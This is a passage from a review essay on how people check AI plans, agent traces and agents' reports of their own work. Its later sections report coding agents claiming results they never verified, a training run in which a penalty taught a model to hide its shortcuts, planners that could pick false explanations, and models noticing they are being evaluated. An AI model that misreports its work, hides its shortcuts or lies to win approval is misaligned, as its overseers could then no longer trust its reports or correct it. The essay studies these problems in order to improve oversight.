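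In *Less or More*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested layout on a much smaller screen, a simulated smartwatch. Forty-four people watched videos of everyday activities and imagined they were wearing the camera. The watch then recommended an action, such as opening an app, which they could accept or dismiss. The explanation was either ordinary text or four short items with icons, which gave the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using.

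Text explanations added more than twice as much time to each decision as the four items did, and people found them more effort to read. People accepted recommendations about seven percentage points more often with the four items than with either text or no explanation. However, they tended to be less satisfied with the items than with the text (p = 0.053), and many wanted more detail.

So layout can affect acceptance and satisfaction in opposite directions. The result doesn't show whether people made better decisions, because the researchers didn't report acceptance separately for good and bad recommendations. By design, the system had low confidence in half of the recommendations, so accepting more wasn't necessarily an improvement. The four items may have let people see quickly that a recommendation fitted the situation, or may just have made it look well founded.

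### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Many of these results suggest that explanations mainly persuade. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that whether they do depends on how much effort an explanation saves. In their account, people weigh the effort and benefits of checking the AI's answer against those of accepting it. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the answer without doing either.

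A simple version of the idea, which is not the researchers' own formula, is that checking a plan is worthwhile if:

q × L > c

Checking a plan is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average. If a check always finds the error, the average saving is the chance that the plan is wrong multiplied by the time lost by accepting a wrong plan. Suppose one delivery plan in twenty is wrong and a wrong plan loses the depot 200 minutes. A check then saves 10 minutes on average. A driver who needs 15 minutes to work through the route has good reason to skip the check, but a map that exposes any error in two minutes makes checking worthwhile. If the planner improves until only one plan in 200 is wrong, a check saves just one minute on average, and even the map isn't worth using. Explanations therefore need to be quicker to check as planners improve.

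Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account using mazes with four possible exits. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). In the smallest, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the route saved them little effort. The researchers had also expected a benefit in the medium mazes but didn't find one. In later studies, overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to check. A written list of moves ("left, up, right…") was harder to check because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. Overreliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

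This is good evidence that people aren't bound to overrely on AI, but the maze was an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, and the whole maze was on the screen for comparison. Someone checking a truck route on a road map can similarly see if it uses a road that doesn't exist. But if the planner and the map both use the bridge's old weight limit, the checker won't see that the truck is now too heavy to cross.

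Later work suggests that help can speed up people's decisions without making answers easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were correct using the full source document, relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, people could check answers against the source more easily, and they worked faster than with the full document and about as well. With the explanation, they were also quick, but they relied too much on this second AI output and were less accurate. Long answers could make this overreliance worse.

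For a delivery plan, this favours showing the council's notice about the bridge rather than a paragraph arguing that the large truck can't cross it. A driver could see the date on the notice and realise that the limit has since changed. The relevant line of the notice should probably appear next to the step that depends on it, since most people in the source experiments didn't click the links.

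## Can people find errors in the record of an agent's steps?

An agent makes many of its choices after someone has approved its plan. For example, a plan may include "find the ticket price" without specifying what the agent will do if the price isn't on the page. Users often leave an agent running while they do something else, then return to a finished task and a *trace*, the step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly, they would have to find the mistake in the trace.

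### What an agent's user sees

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Its user sees:

- a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent starts
- a description of each action, such as a click or a search, grouped under the step of the plan it belongs to
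- a live view of the agent's browser during the run, and a series of screenshots afterwards
- a summary of each group of actions, which replaces the full list once the agent finishes that step
- a final answer, with any files the agent has made

Mozannar and colleagues collapse finished steps so that the screen doesn't overwhelm people. The user can reopen a step to see its actions and click on an action to see the matching screenshot. Users can also run several tasks at once, which makes them more likely to check the trace after the run instead of watching the agent work.

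### Errors that people missed

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this interface and some alternatives in three studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the plans, step in during a run and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

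| Task | Wrong results | An error behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| List all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the relevant section |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find |

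These are failures of the person and the agent together, and in some of them the person did notice the error. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the child's price. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. As in the currency task described earlier, people could notice an error without managing to correct it.

People found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Some didn't follow up on their doubts. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

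The aquarium error was easy to miss because nothing had visibly gone wrong and the result was a believable sum of money. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error with 36 people who used a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, either because their own checks were too general to expose the defect or because they misread the evidence of it.

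Experience may help people know what to look for. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who thought a type of failure was plausible but had never experienced it rated it less noticeable than did people who had experienced it. But people can only report failures they noticed, so those with experience of a failure may have seen only its more obvious forms.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried to make the trace shorter. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They used three kinds of summary:

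- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A *citation summary* explained the answer in a short text, with links from names and actions to screenshots.
- A *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticking those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests.

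The full trace was available with all three.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. For example, it can show that the agent opened the right web page but not that it stopped reading halfway down.

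The specification directs people's attention to the result. It was also the slowest to use, and people checked the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from making people look at the evidence. Several participants disliked having to do this, because the specification's lists gave them little sense of what the agent had done and in what order.

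The ranking of the three designs is uncertain because each design had its own set of three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The difference between 65% and 39% is 15 correct judgements out of 23 versus 9, and one unusually difficult task could account for much of it.

People's preferences were also inconclusive. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first.

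### From requirements down to the evidence

These two studies present designers with a dilemma. The full list of actions contains the details that would expose an error but is too long for most people to read, while a summary is short enough to read but may leave out those details. A medium-length version doesn't solve this, because the designer can't know in advance which detail will be wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and gave people a better way to navigate it. Their new interface starts with the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement has a green tick if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't find out, or a red cross if the evidence contradicts it. Clicking an icon beside a requirement or assumption scrolls the trace to the relevant text and highlights the relevant part of a screenshot.

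For the aquarium task, such a list might show a yellow question mark beside "Find the price of a child's ticket". The user could click it to see the page where the agent looked, without reading every action that led there.

The list of assumptions helps with a different problem. The correct answer may depend on facts the user never mentioned. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that a family lived in Washington State when it priced children's museum tickets, but that they lived elsewhere when it priced aquarium tickets. The museum showed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website had a box that residents needed to tick. Only two participants in the first study noticed the assumption about the aquarium. Someone reading the list could correct that assumption at once, but would still need the agent to redo the calculation.

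### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The third study compared the new interface with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong. The researchers asked them to spend about five minutes on each answer and let them use the web freely.

The paper reports the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that effects on time, accuracy and confidence share one scale:

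g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / S

M₁ is the average with the new interface and M₀ the average with the old one. S is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval for g |
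|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time per wrong answer caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

When people caught a wrong answer, they took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives a standardized difference of −0.67, or −0.65 after the small-sample correction (J = 0.97). If the times follow a bell curve, the average time with the new interface would be shorter than about 74% of the times with the old one.

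The small gain in accuracy, from 73% to 77%, came from accepting more right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain is two extra correct judgements out of 48, both on right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. So "faster error finding" means only that people took less time over the errors they caught.

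People were also more confident about the errors they missed, possibly because of the green ticks. The researchers wrote the lists by hand and followed the trace even when it was wrong, so a requirement that the agent falsely reported as complete got a tick. One participant complained that the ticks made the system seem completely certain. Nobody tested the interface without them, but an obvious alternative to try would be a version that linked each requirement to its evidence and let readers decide whether it was met.

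Twelve people aren't enough to measure these effects well. By a standard calculation, a comparison in which 12 people try both versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, the interval for time per caught error includes no effect, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The calculations for caught errors and for confidence also overstate their precision, because they treat each judgement as independent although several came from the same person.

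Small studies are better at revealing how people go wrong than how often. If several people in a group of 12 accept an answer because the process looks sensible, designers should still take the problem seriously. The study also tested the interface under unusually good conditions. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two versions, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

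### How developers check agents at work

Software developers have more practice with agents than most people. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 developers described how they oversee the agents they use. Their accounts fall into four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
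- *Co-planning* means working out the plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result afterwards.

The developers rarely monitored the agents in real time, and most never actively followed the agents' reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly because the developers gave them small tasks, which made it easier to wait and check the result.

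Review was hard too. Developers found it slow to understand code they hadn't written, and each time they asked for a correction, they had to look through everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes.
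- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations to the amount of material, and the practices probably work most of the time. But the plan comes before the run, so developers who treat it as a record of what the agent did miss the errors that a trace could reveal. Developers who rely on tests would miss silent defects like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Those who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects skip the check where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

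Developers differed in how closely they reviewed agents' work. One read and approved every line of code for a large system, because other people would rely on knowing how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing important work more closely is a sensible way to ration attention if developers can tell which jobs are important.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, so the findings may not reflect how people handle longer tasks or work with fewer resources. However, Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose experienced users, and they expect less experienced users to find oversight harder.

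### Inspecting and forking a run

Long traces also make errors awkward to correct. A user who finds a bad decision halfway through a run can tell the agent to fix it and carry on, which may leave the decision's effects in place, or start again and lose the good work. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that lets users *fork* a coding agent's run instead. The user picks an earlier step and gives a new instruction, and the agent continues from there on a separate branch.

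VibeTrace divides a run into cards, one for each part of the task. Each card shows the agent's actions as a chain of icons. Larger icons took more time, and failed actions are red. Clicking on an icon opens the full record of that action. The display uses recorded actions because developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed doubted the summaries that agents write about their own work. (Whether such summaries are accurate is a separate problem from whether people can follow them.)

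In one example, a user asked an agent to build a website that suggests meals. The user didn't like the colours and visual style the agent chose, so they went back to the step just before it started building and told it to settle the design first. The new branch kept the earlier discussion of what the website should do, which a restart would have erased.

Yan and colleagues tested the display on 20 people, who answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the coding agent's ordinary log. This is strong evidence that people can extract information more quickly and accurately from the display. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because people knew from the questions what to look for and, in some cases, that there was an error to find. The test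 didn't include forking. Eight experienced users tried the whole system and liked it, but that study had no comparison group.

The red icons also miss some errors, such as the agent's estimate of the aquarium price, because they mark only actions that failed to run. And not every red icon matters. In another example, a user found three failures in a research task. The first was a search that hit a usage limit, but the agent's later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent had no tool for writing files, and they stopped it from producing the web page the user had asked for.

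### Which steps should a trace bring forward?

If people will read only part of a trace, a good display should show them the steps most likely to matter. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for where errors began in 95 failed runs. In the runs where they could measure the error's position, it typically entered 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The failure usually became visible much later.

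People had previously marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of these runs. In 37 of the 88, Wang and colleagues' analysis found that the error began earlier, often with a wrong assumption in the plan or the agent's list of facts. Someone who works backwards from the bad result may therefore stop too soon.

Failures most often began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information (42%) or invented facts or results (26%). In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Of those 68 runs, the agents acted on the evidence in only seven, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19.

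*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. They completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. These results suggest that a display can leave resolved errors in the background, but that even one unresolved error is worth showing.

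Together, these findings favour bringing forward four kinds of step:

- early decisions about what the task means and how to do it
- facts and figures for which the trace contains no source
- observations that contradict something the agent goes on to rely on
- errors that remain unresolved

The first and second would have drawn attention to the aquarium assumptions and the estimated ticket price. The third would be harder to automate, because a program would have to detect the contradiction that the agent missed.

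A display that flags apparent contradictions might also raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results don't show how often successful runs contain them. Suppose that one run in ten fails, and that the display flags 72% of failed runs and 30% of successful ones. (The 72% is close to their figure, and the other numbers are invented.) In that case, only about one flagged run in five would have failed, and users might soon learn to ignore the flags.

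Another weakness of the analysis is that a language model identified the origins and the contradictory evidence, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether people would agree with it. The model's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the labelled runs, though its task differed slightly from the labellers'.

Some early errors also need to be caught before the run ends. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone reading the end of that trace would see only an agent waiting. Forking the run from before the mistake would let the agent try again, but it wouldn't restore the account's name or unsend the message.

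In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested having people check an agent's work during a run. They first watched eight people use existing agents and found that people located errors by reading the history from the beginning. They then designed a method that places checks where they should minimise the total time for a task, including the time people spend checking, correcting and redoing work. Among 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the checks during the run.

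The saving makes sense if errors tend to enter early. If an agent makes a mistake at step 9 of 50, catching it at step 15 rather than at the end means redoing 7 steps instead of 42. The person checking at step 15 also has a much shorter trace to read. But an early check helps only if the person recognises the mistake, and an estimated ticket price would look as believable at step 15 as at step 50.

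## Does a well-fitted explanation still report what the planner did?

Developers who skim an agent's summary instead of its trace rely on the summary being accurate. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the planner did and why. Readers usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it alone, because a false explanation can be just as clear and well suited to them as a true one.

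### How a readable explanation can mislead

An explanation may leave out something that matters. Suppose the depot's manager reads, "The small truck will deliver everything in 60 minutes." This is true, but it doesn't mention that the plan depends on the bridge's old weight limit.

An explanation may also misstate a correct result. In the version of the family afternoon where the match clashes with both cooking and shopping, the parent must give up both to get to the match. If a language model writes "give up cooking or shopping", the parent may give up only one and still miss the match.

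Or an explanation may give a reason that didn't determine the plan. On the building site, it might give robot r1's success rate as the reason r1 got the plumbing, when the planner chose r1 for its shorter route.

These faults need different checks. Comparing the explanation with a full record can reveal a missing fact, and comparing it with the planner's formal result can reveal a bad paraphrase. To test a reason, someone has to change it and see whether the plan changes. For example, the manager could set the worker's success rate to 100% and run the planner again. If the robot still gets the plumbing, its reliability probably wasn't the reason it got the job. This test can miss a real reason when two reasons were each enough to produce the plan, because the other one still produces it. With an agent, the manager would have to repeat the test several times, since its plans can vary even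 when nothing has changed.

### What coding agents report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' accounts of their work with what the agents did in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. For each session, they used the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions, and its final message to the user, which they treated as its report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the software that runs the agent records the log.

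To compare these records, the researchers sorted their contents into six types of action, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. In the invented example below, an agent updates the depot's route-planning program.

| Step | Plan | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the program | Read the program |
| 2 | Download the council's current weight limits | Read an old file of weight limits |
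| 3 | Put the limits into the program | Put the limits into the program |
| 4 | Run the tests | Run the tests |
| 5 | Write a note for the drivers | Run the tests again |

The agent then reports, "I downloaded the current limits, put them into the program and ran the tests."

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions the report refers to) / (all logged actions)

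The report refers to two of the five logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

*Divergence* measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − (planned steps that the log contains in the planned order) / (all planned steps)

The log contains three of the five planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A third measure shows whether the report is closer to the plan or to the log. It is the share of the report's claims that fit the plan, in order, minus the share that fit the log. All three claims fit the plan but only two fit the log, so the result is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan. It is positive here because the agent reported a download that it had planned but never made.

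In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The researchers also had a language model reconstruct each log from the report alone. Its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20 out of a perfect 1, so a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report was a weak predictor of those changes.

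Agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average. This didn't make developers any more likely to correct the code later, so departing from the plan isn't a fault in itself. When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to be closer to the log than to the plan. But the further they departed from the plan, the closer their reports moved to it (correlation 0.55). A developer who treats the plan as a record of the work may therefore think the report confirms it, even when the agent did something else.

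### What the coding study can't show

The omission figure sounds worse than it is because both it and the reconstruction score mostly reflect how short the reports were. Each claim could match at most one action, so "I renamed the variable in 39 files" would count as one action even if it described 39. A typical session had 59 actions, while a typical report had four claims. Even if all four were accurate, omission would be at least 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93, and the median was 0.95. A correct list of four actions out of 59 would score only about 0.13 for reconstruction, and the median was 0.14.

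For oversight, which actions a report leaves out matters more than how many. About 0.3% of the logged actions appeared hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A report that mentions one such deletion and omits 50 file reads is more useful than one that does the opposite, but its omission score would be worse. A better measure would be the share of irreversible actions that reports mention.

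The drift towards the plan could also come partly from how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified the actions. If an agent edits a file by running a command, they might classify the action as running a command in the log but as writing in the plan and the report. The agent would then seem to have departed from its plan, and an accurate report would seem to follow the plan instead of the log. They found that the drift remained after they adjusted for the length of each record, but that adjustment wouldn't correct this kind of error.

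The researchers used a language model for two parts of the analysis and checked both by hand. The first part was extracting planned steps from the agents' prose. It passed the check, scoring 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75 that they had set beforehand.

The second was deciding whether the log supported a claim when simple matching couldn't settle it, and this check failed. On 99 claims, the model and the hand coding agreed 56% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 45%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

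κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.19

The model found support for 66 of the claims, while the hand coding found support for only 36.

So the study can't establish how often agents' reports are false. The language model labeled 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from that figure. They think the true share is higher because the model was lenient. The hand coding doesn't give the true share either, because it covered only claims that were difficult to match. The study was also limited to coding agents, and 83% of the sessions used one tool, Claude Code.

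The hand-checked examples are still useful because they show what to look for. In one report, the agent claimed "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another session, the agent reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces should flag any claimed result that no logged action could have verified. This would catch claims about tests that never ran, but it would miss cases where the tests ran and checked the wrong thing.

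### A proved answer in unchecked words

Explanations from classical planners have an advantage here because much of their content can be proved. In Fouilhé and colleagues' dialogue system, for example, another planner could use the same planning model to verify every conflict between goals.

There can be hundreds of these conflicts, so the language model that puts them into English may also have to select and summarise. Fouilhé and colleagues say the main challenge in evaluating this step is measuring whether a summary is correct, which they leave outside the scope of their paper. The user reads a sentence based on a proved result, but nobody has measured how often the sentence matches it.

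Some answers don't involve a new calculation. The system passes follow-up questions straight to the language model, which answers from the conversation so far. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, they found that some of the errors occurred because the system treated a question as a follow-up when it needed a new calculation. Users typically responded by asking for clarification, but a user who got an answer that sounded confident might not have. The interface shows its interpretation of the question before it gives a calculated answer, which offers users a clue about which answers were calculated.

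One way to avoid bad paraphrases is to use fixed sentences, as the template version of the system did. Someone can proofread each sentence once and reuse it, and people did about as well with the templates as with the dialogue.

A second program could also turn each sentence back into sets of goals and compare them with the original result. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of paraphrases are wrong and the comparison catches four out of five of these. Only 1% of the language model's sentences would then be wrong and still reach users. The comparison should easily catch the mistake in "Give up cooking or shopping", which turns one set of two goals into two sets of one goal each.

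### False explanations that work better than true ones

Model reconciliation normally allows only corrections that are true in the planner's own model. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) point out that a planner without this restriction could use false statements to make an explanation shorter or easier to understand.

At the depot, explaining why the small truck should carry the larger load took two facts, the weight limit and the roadworks. The false statement "The large truck has broken down" would be enough on its own, because it would make the small truck's two trips the best plan in the user's model. A search for the shortest explanation would therefore return the lie. The driver who knows that the council has raised the weight limit would not see the old limit in the explanation, and so couldn't correct it.

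This can happen without anyone intending harm. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people recruited online whether such lies are acceptable. The participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One asks why the other is taking a roundabout route. To answer honestly, the other would have to list several piles of rubble, but falsely claiming that a certain door is blocked would explain the route just as well. One group imagined telling this lie to a human teammate, another judged a robot that told it to a human, and a third imagined telling it to a robot.

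People tended to find the lie acceptable, and about 60% approved when the teammate being deceived was a robot. If the teammate was likely to find out, approval no longer outweighed disapproval, except when the teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios, which also included other kinds of manipulation, people tended to be clearly for or against the behaviour.

This study can't show whether people would believe a false explanation, because nobody received one. The participants knew the truth and knew that the lie would help the team. Someone deciding whether to approve a plan doesn't know either of these things. They can't know in advance that the plan is good, and a lie hides the facts they need to check it, even if the plan is good.

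The participants also judged an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route, that two parts of the building weren't connected on that side. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it, and support was stronger when a robot gave it.

Formal explanations of plans often give facts about the planning model that the search may never have used. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people, considers whether such explanations are a form of lying, and whether minimal explanations are too, since they may exploit the user's false beliefs to stay short. For simplicity, it reserves the word "lies" for information that the system has marked as false.

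When a user is judging a single plan from a classical planner, it usually doesn't matter whether the search used the reason given in the explanation. If the weight limit rules out the large truck, the user has a good reason to reject that truck even if the planner never considered it. The actual reason matters more to an algorithm designer who wants to know why the planner missed a better plan. It also matters more with agents, because users often have no planning model to check the plan against, and the agent's stated reason may be the main evidence for the plan.

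### What happens when explanations affect the reward

Designers can also encourage false explanations without meaning to. Chakraborti and colleagues describe versions of model reconciliation that learn from users which facts make an action seem sensible, instead of using a model of what users believe. They warn that these explanations may stop being true and become whatever users find satisfying. Rewarding acceptance, as COMPASS does, creates a similar risk.

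The problem can get worse when the reward also shapes the agent's behaviour. If designers penalise an agent for admitting to something, it can avoid the penalty by no longer doing it or by no longer mentioning it. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a delivery plan if it skips checking the weight limit and 7 if it checks, because checking takes time. The designers subtract 5 points whenever the agent admits in its explanation that it skipped the check (these figures are invented).

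| What the agent does | Penalty for admitting it | Penalty for skipping the check |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the check and admits it | 5 | 5 |
| Skips the check and doesn't mention it | 10 | 5 |
| Checks the limit | 7 | 7 |

With the first penalty, the agent earns the most by skipping the check and saying nothing about it. The second penalty applies whenever the log contains no check, regardless of the explanation, so the agent earns the most by checking.

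Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the share of shortcuts that a model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% after a penalty reached its written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

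A sensible precaution would be to keep the agent's original reasoning out of the reward and have a separate model rewrite it for each reader. The rewrite could still leave things out or get them wrong, but people could compare it with the original. The original might be unfaithful too, though nobody would have trained it to please its readers.

### Records to check an explanation against

Three kinds of record could help people check whether an explanation is faithful.

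| Record | What it can help check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Whether the plan works and whether an alternative would be worse | Whether the facts in the model are true |
| Action log | What the agent did and in what order | Why the agent did it |
| Readings of internal activity | What may have influenced the agent's choice | Whether the reading itself is correct |

The planning model is the strongest of these for checking a plan, because a program can test the explanation's claims against it. Agents often have no planning model, so the log is usually the best record of their work. An agent with command-line access might alter or delete the log, so it should be stored where the agent can't do either.

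Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan, the log and the report together. The interface could mark planned steps that the agent never carried out and actions that it never planned. In the depot example, the user would immediately see that the agent had read an old file instead of downloading the current limits. They would not have to search the whole trace, which people find slow and tiring.

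The log can't show why the agent used the old file. Researchers are trying to find such reasons by reading the network's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A vague description would make the activation hard to rebuild, so training favours descriptions that carry information about it.

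These readings can reveal things that neither the log nor the explanation contains. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, such readings indicated that a model had registered "this is an evaluation" on 26% of the problems in a coding test. That would help people judge whether an agent's good behaviour in a test will continue in real use.

But a reading is also written by a language model, so it needs checking too. The same commentary notes that readings can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the network researchers examine. It recommends confirming repeated themes by other means before relying on them. It also warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking readings would make the method less useful for audits, a problem that also arises with written reasoning.

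For now, a reading that contradicts an agent's explanation is a good reason to investigate the plan further, but agreement is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.
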